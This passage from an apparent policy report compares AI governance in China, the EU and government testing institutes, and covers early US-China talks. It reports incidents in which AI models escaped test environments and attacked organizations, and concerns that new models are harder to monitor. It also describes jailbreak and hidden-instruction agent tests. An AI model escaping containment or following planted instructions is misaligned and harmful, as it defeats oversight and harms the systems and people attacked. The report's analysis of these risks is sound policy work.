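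CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts abroad, bring its members together and collect commitments from companies, as it did in July 2025. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. Its members do the testing under their own names. A foreign institute that wants to compare methods with China can therefore contact CnAISDA, but it would have to arrange the work with a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. Any findings that might delay a launch would have to go to the CAC.

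### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese companies generally publish less about severe risks than the leading American ones, though several have begun to publish more. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in disclosing more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still thought that disclosures across the industry did not adequately address important kinds of risk. Alibaba has published an account of its alignment work, adversarial testing and content-screening tools. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarizes that account.

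Published documents cover only part of the testing done in China. The CAC holds test results for every public chatbot in the country, which outsiders never see. But those results mostly concern content, so they can't make up for missing tests on weapons or loss of control.

Outside tests provide better evidence. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports models' scores on Concordia AI's risk index, where a higher score means more risk. Over one year, the highest score of any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first, then fell in cyber offence. This suggests that Chinese developers can reduce a risk when they work on it, although an index that combines several measurements can't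 show what they changed.

The more recent figures are worse. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform a month before, so some of the increase may come from a change in method. Three months earlier it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

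A major state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, but the incidents in Framework 3.0 have made that judgement harder to defend. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can register to have their models assessed, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, but registration is voluntary, so those with the weakest safeguards can stay away.

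Some developers changed their behaviour in the autumn of 2026. According to Concordia AI's briefs of September and October, Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, and Moonshot AI restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. The staged release is probably the most significant of these changes, because Z.ai is known for open weights and releasing a model in stages leaves time to find problems before copies can no longer be recalled.

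### Content control or a working approval process

One reading of this record is that China has a strict system for controlling content and has added safety language to it. Both the binding tests and enforcement support this reading. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to rules for particular sectors. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders will not take Beijing's safety speeches seriously while every Chinese frontier developer has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. It proposes a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

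The rules can also be read as building administrative capacity. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argued that each new rule gives officials more experience and leaves tools, such as the algorithm registry, that later rules can reuse. The CAC already receives test results before a public launch and can refuse to let a service open. Many governments that talk more about catastrophic risk lack these powers. The powers could serve safety if TC260 added biological and cyber risks to the 31 risks in its standard, with tests of what a model can do and much stricter pass marks.

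The readings are compatible, since one describes what the system is for now and the other what it could do. But the second understates how hard the change would be. Trained staff with a list of rules can check whether an answer about history is acceptable, while checking whether a model gives real help with a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and questions that are dangerous to publish. The filing also comes too late for some dangers, because a model can escape control or help thieves while its developer is still using it internally. The CAC publishes the services it accepts but doesn't explain its refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever held back a model over a severe risk.

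For now, a foreign regulator would learn little about those risks from a Chinese filing, so there is no basis for mutual recognition. Aligning individual duties is more promising. For example, China already requires a new assessment after an important update, and another government could agree with China on which updates count as important without accepting Chinese test results.

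## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI by use. For example, it sets strict duties for software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Chapter V sets rules for general-purpose models themselves, including rules on severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Unlike a chatbot provider in China, a company can release a model in the EU without a regulator's approval.

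### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

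A model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is presumed to belong to this class. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant articles, lists the grounds for doing so, including the training data, the number of business and end users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use.

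This second route could matter for Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual estimate, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out, but the presumption would not have covered it. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold.

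### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who holds the documents and answers the regulator's questions.

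Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The law applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into one's own product and offering that product in the EU also counts as placing it on the market. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

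In practice, the Act's reach depends on how much business a company has in Europe. OpenAI and Google sell there, but a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's parameters for free and has no European office or revenue would be hard to fine. An order to withdraw the model would come too late, because people could already have downloaded it.

### The safety and security chapter

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters say the Commission appointed them as independent experts nine months before the code was published.

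A company starts by writing a framework that describes how it will assess and limit systemic risk throughout a model's life. It chooses trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests during development. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next level of danger. Much of this comes from the Seoul commitments of 2024, but here the company must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of the framework.

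Next, the company identifies the risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others and describe how each could lead to harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework from the same month covers very similar risks, so the two lists would be easy to match. Few entries would match between the EU's list and the 31 risks in China's binding standard.

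The company measures a risk by combining model tests with outside evidence, such as incident data and research, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities using the tools and techniques a realistic attacker would have, because a model that fails at hacking when given a single prompt may succeed when given a few hours and software tools.

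The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. Suppose a company's second tier for cyber offence is breaking into a small, poorly defended network unaided, and its third is doing the same to a well-defended one. If a new model reaches the second tier and comes close to the third, the company must leave a safety margin for test errors and for later improvements in how people use the model, so it can't simply report that the model fell short of the third tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

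Companies still set their own tiers, as they did after Seoul, and two companies could put the same model in different ones. But a regulator with the power to fine them can now examine their reasons.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is a sizeable loophole as long as few organizations can test whether a model could help with biological weapons. However, a company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty.

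The results go into a model report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes the outside evaluators' findings. The AI Office can object, but by then the model may have millions of users, or its parameters may be on the internet.

The company states which attackers its security measures are meant to keep out, and these must include insiders as well as criminals and other non-state outsiders. The code also covers the possibility that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage them, and lists isolated test environments among the protections. A year later, this turned out to be one of the most relevant passages in the code. Other commitments cover who in the company is responsible for each risk and how quickly the company must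 report serious incidents.

### What signing gives a company, and who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that signatories can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the code's objectives, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

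Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole code in April 2026 and 21 by September. The eight firms no longer listed were all small or little known. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI, which had called the copyright part an overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or risk tiers. But Meta's legal position is hardly more certain without the code, because it has to work out for itself what "assess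 and mitigate" means.

No Chinese developer appears on either list. The OECD's reporting form was apparently closed to Chinese companies, but any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU code. Some Chinese developers may think their models fall below the threshold, or see little European business to protect. The Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission chairs to discuss how to apply the code, has no Chinese members.

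### The digital omnibus

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the digital omnibus, which mainly delayed compliance deadlines. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, is now 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

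The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) describes, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The EU kept to its timetable for the model rules, so it now enforces its rules for frontier models well before most of its rules for particular uses. This helps in connecting regimes, since other governments' frontier rules also mostly concern models.

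### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. On 10 August a further regulation took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how a provider must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can defend itself.

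In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, involving three companies.

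The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public and for reports from whistleblowers and from companies that build on others' models.

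The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself.

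OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a bulletin of the Future of Life Institute. The Office also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

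On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

Any case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the breaches happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October therefore doubted that the Commission could act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale, since the exemption ends at release. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the EU's rules have the same gap as China's.

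Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results. Without that ability, the AI Office can tell whether a model report is complete but not whether it is true, and a foreign regulator would gain little by relying on the report.

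### Do EU rules spread abroad?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how the size of the EU's market spreads its rules to other countries. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than meeting the stricter standard. They may then press their own governments to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors face the same costs.

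Some of the code fits this description well. A developer trains a frontier model once, and can't protect its parameters from theft only in Europe. It would also make little sense to test whether a model can help with weapons and then act on the result only in Europe. When the code came out, CSET suggested that it might indicate which practices would shape expectations worldwide. Most leading American developers signed it, although their government accused the Commission of forcing them to.

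Companies can much more easily vary a model's release by country. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer European customers its models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company that can keep a model out of Europe has less reason to change what it does elsewhere.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is perhaps the foreign law most similar to the EU's AI Act. It sets special duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Korea set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below the Korean threshold.

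Similar rules elsewhere are also weak evidence of EU influence. A government that now requires safety frameworks may have copied the companies that wrote them after the Seoul summit, before the EU code existed. The same caution applies to rules on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, signed a separate EU code on labelling in 2026, but China's labelling rules had been in force since autumn 2025.

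The EU's recent conduct fits less well with a strong Brussels effect. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times found in September that the Act had gone from blueprint to "cautionary tale", and that fears about competitiveness were slowing it down. European leaders had not decided whether to regulate further, partly because of the cost if other countries did not follow. They would worry less about this if they expected the market to spread their rules abroad.

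The US government has also resisted. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged that it opposes international regulation because it thinks such rules would hold back innovation. She is still seeking an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported that the EU saw a better chance of an agreement, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that it would take time.

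So far the effect looks real but narrow. It is strongest for work that a company does once per model, such as testing and security, and for companies that sell in Europe, most of which are American. The CAC's pass marks matter far more than the code to a Chinese developer that earns its money at home, and the EU has not yet shown that it can change that.

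## Government testing institutes and their joint tests, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test AI models, so that the government could check developers' claims itself. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Neither institute could block a model's release or order a company to hand the model over, so both relied on developers to give access voluntarily.

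### The US–UK agreement and tests before release

The UK and US governments agreed a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, including common methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also explore exchanging staff, and share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. For example, an institute's contract with a developer may forbid it to pass on what it knows about an unreleased model.

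They first tested a model together before release in autumn 2024. The model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 followed in December. "Together" is a generous word for it. As US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains, the two AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) ran "separate but complementary" tests. The American staff used 40 public hacking challenges, and the British used 47, of which 32 were private. Each institute compared the new model with several earlier ones:

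| New model | Institute and test | New model solved | Best earlier model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US, all 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US, all 40 challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK, "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

In the American tests, the new Claude was no better at hacking than its predecessors, while o1 was clearly better. The British results suggest the reverse. The two sets of results don't quite contradict each other, because the tasks differed and 2.5 percentage points on a set of 40 challenges is only one challenge. But a government that saw only one set could have misjudged which release deserved more attention.

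US AISI and UK AISI (December 2024) tested an early version of o1 and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This version had trouble using software tools, so staff rewrote prompts and added ways to recover from errors. The institutes warned that a better-adapted version might score higher, and they cautioned against reading the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

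The institutes agreed more closely on safeguards. Both got around Claude's protections against harmful requests, and the American institute did so mostly with publicly known methods. Their biology results cannot be compared because the British institute did not publish its findings. The American institute reported that Claude sometimes beat human experts on biology research questions when it had access to specialist software.

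### The same test in three countries

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. This small exercise is still the most direct evidence on whether governments get the same result from the same test.

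The institutes chose easy public tests because they were studying the testing process rather than the model. On one test, of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Staff shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the institutes had set different limits on how much the model could write and that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. A model that reasons correctly gets no credit if it reaches the length limit before stating its answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

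A second test measured reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer. Its score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Institute | Maths, after corrections (%) | Reading (F1) | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
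| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |

The gap in maths came mostly from a technical error. The gap in reading arose because the American staff chose to spend extra time finding instructions that suited the model. If a law had imposed duties on any model that scored above 80 on this test, Llama would have been covered in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore, even though no institute had made a mistake. The stated margins of error would not have revealed this problem, because they are far smaller than the differences between set-ups.

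### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The second exercise, completed by February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the models in every language. Another AI model then graded the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked its grades.

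Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and their safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. Japan also ran the Japanese tests itself, on a slightly different computing set-up. It found that 63.7% of jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model, compared with 26.3% in English. The joint results show the same weakness, since only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreaking attempts in Japanese were acceptable. The exact figures are hard to compare because Japan's came from automated grading.

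The AI grading was the weakest part of the exercise. The AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Japan's team published a fuller breakdown for 400 answers from each model. Human graders found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI grader missed 40 of them. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30. It never rejected an answer that human graders accepted. The Japanese team thought it promising as a screening tool, which seems generous given that it missed about half of the unacceptable answers from one model and nearly two-thirds from the other.

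Human graders also disagreed with each other, though less. When a model's answer passed in English and failed in another language, or the reverse, the model had said something different in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the graders had judged similar answers differently. French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader found them detailed enough to be useful to a criminal. Canada's graders found that one prompt meant to test for copyright infringement was harmless under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there. Shared software can't resolve a disagreement like this, because the countries have different laws.

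The exercise also included cybersecurity tests, which Britain ran. The institutes agreed on prompts before they started. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this made the results quicker to review than those of the first exercise.

### Agents

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This time the institutes tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members. The United States, which had helped run the first exercise and analyse the second, is not on the list, although the cyber tests used software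 that its institute had written.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or website containing hidden instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was vague or carelessly worded, so a safe agent would stop and ask. On average across languages, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

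These rates are difficult to interpret because they mix safety with competence. Canada's graders noticed that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at carrying out any instructions in Farsi. The graders therefore expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Canada's analysis also gives the better agent a pass rate of 57% in English, while France's gives 60%, possibly because the two teams treated unusable runs differently.

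AI graders did worse at judging agents than at judging chatbots. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and both AI graders classed the request as benign.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open-weight models and two public sets of hacking challenges. They started from the same settings, then changed one at a time. The choice of challenges mattered most to the success rate. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped.

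The number of attempts also affected the results. For 57% of the challenges in the easier set, one model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others, so two laboratories that each tried once could easily have reported opposite results. Uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts. The multilingual grades came from only one run per language.

Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One challenge told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The write-up also contradicts itself. The detailed results, which the data support, show that one model gets worse as the randomness of its output increases and the other is unaffected, but the key findings swap the two. A regulator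 who read only the summary would choose the wrong settings for both models.

Some members have also run tests in smaller groups. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents leak sensitive data while doing customer service and office work.

### How "safety" left the names

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

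The United States continued to cooperate with allies under CAISI's new mission. In September and October 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These non-binding memoranda cover several technologies, and each provides for CAISI to work with the partner's AI institute on measurement and standards for AI models. The deals extended the kind of cooperation agreed with Britain in 2024 to Japan and South Korea, but with more emphasis on helping industry.

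The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST renamed its industry consortium in May 2026, again dropping "safety", and the consortium's new tasks include promoting American AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of the consortium's six groups still works on chemical and biological security, so some safety work continues under the new name.

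The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. It also accurately describes the Network's earlier work, since all three exercises were mainly about how to test. But members that agree to "measurement" do not thereby commit to act on a bad result.

### The San Diego principles and the Seoul guide

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles that members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the model accordingly. They should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and give estimates of uncertainty. The report should describe each evaluation separately, with main findings that a non-specialist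 can follow. Tests should also resemble real use and take account of different languages and cultures.

The exercises had shown why these principles were needed, even though most of them seem like common sense. Applying the second and third alone would have explained the gap in the reading test at once.

Members left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm
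- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a common report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not only the model inside it

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Its rule on comparability is the most useful part for connecting regimes. Evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find the most it can do. Under this rule, the three scores on the reading test could all be valid, provided each institute stated what it was trying to measure. A law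 that relies on such a score would therefore have to specify the test's purpose as well as the pass mark.

The guide builds on draft American guidance from NIST and cites the requirement in the EU's code of practice that tests be valid and reproducible. Following it should therefore make it easier to produce results that both American and European officials can use. It does not oblige either side to accept those results, so it falls well short of mutual recognition. It also leaves out the areas a regulator of frontier models would care about most: agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results.

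Three institutes published papers on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France wrote about setting priorities when resources are limited. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as biological or cyber test questions. The members plan to address AI agents next.

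### Whether to admit China

China has never been a member of the Network. It had no comparable institute when the Network was founded, since CnAISDA, the association that represents Chinese AI safety bodies abroad, appeared three months later. The lack of an institute can't fully explain China's absence, because the exercises were also open to other "government mandated offices". The American position is a bigger obstacle. NIST says CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", aims that would probably make it hard for China to join.

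Chinese experts meet the members elsewhere. Researchers from Tsinghua University took part in the conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Britain's institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel of government nominees has included a Chinese member. These contacts involve research and shared assessments of risk, but not joint testing by governments.

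One argument for admitting China is that Chinese graders would know better how people in China would understand a model's answers. In the exercises, Australia graded the Mandarin answers and Canada graded the Cantonese ones, which it judged by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Another, more practical argument is that Chinese companies publish many of the open-weight models that people in member countries use. If the CAC and CAISI measured the same model differently, it would be better to learn this from an exercise than during an incident.

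However, finding the error in the maths scores required institutes to exchange code and logs. That is harmless for school maths, but the British hacking challenges are mostly private because a developer that obtained the questions could train its model on them and make the test worthless. A biological test could itself be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. The members have not agreed on how much to share with each other, and they would have to be more cautious with a rival. They might also lose the United States, whose role in the exercises had already shrunk by 2025.

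Different definitions of harm would also cause trouble. French and English graders could not always agree about copyright, and China's standard counts harming the national image as a risk. A joint test of "acceptable" answers would soon become a political argument. Maths and simple hacking challenges avoid this problem because their answers are either right or wrong.

Full membership therefore looks unlikely for now, but a separate exercise would avoid most of these objections. Singapore could host it, since it has led much of the Network's testing and already brings Chinese researchers to its conferences. A Chinese laboratory could begin by repeating the maths test on Llama and comparing its score with the three already published. That test requires no secret questions or unreleased model.

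## The first official talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States and China held one official meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, and it ended without an agreement. Six months later their presidents endorsed a single sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House wrote in its published summary of the meeting that both leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result and pointed out that the Chinese statement was vaguer. Neither government said what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

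In private, the Chinese side seemed more interested than its statement suggested. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, as apparently convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in the same article that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

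Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in April 2024 to hold the first session, less than three weeks before it took place. American officials then played down what it could achieve. One told reporters to expect no "deliverables", or concrete results, and described the session as an exchange of views on technical risks that would shape later rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). *US, China to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024) quoted an official who also ruled out joint research and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The most important of those policies were export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

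### One session in Geneva

The two delegations met on 14 May. Each had roughly nine officials, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and the Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Both governments' readouts list the same Chinese bodies, including the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC, the regulator that reviews public chatbots. Neither list includes a defence ministry.

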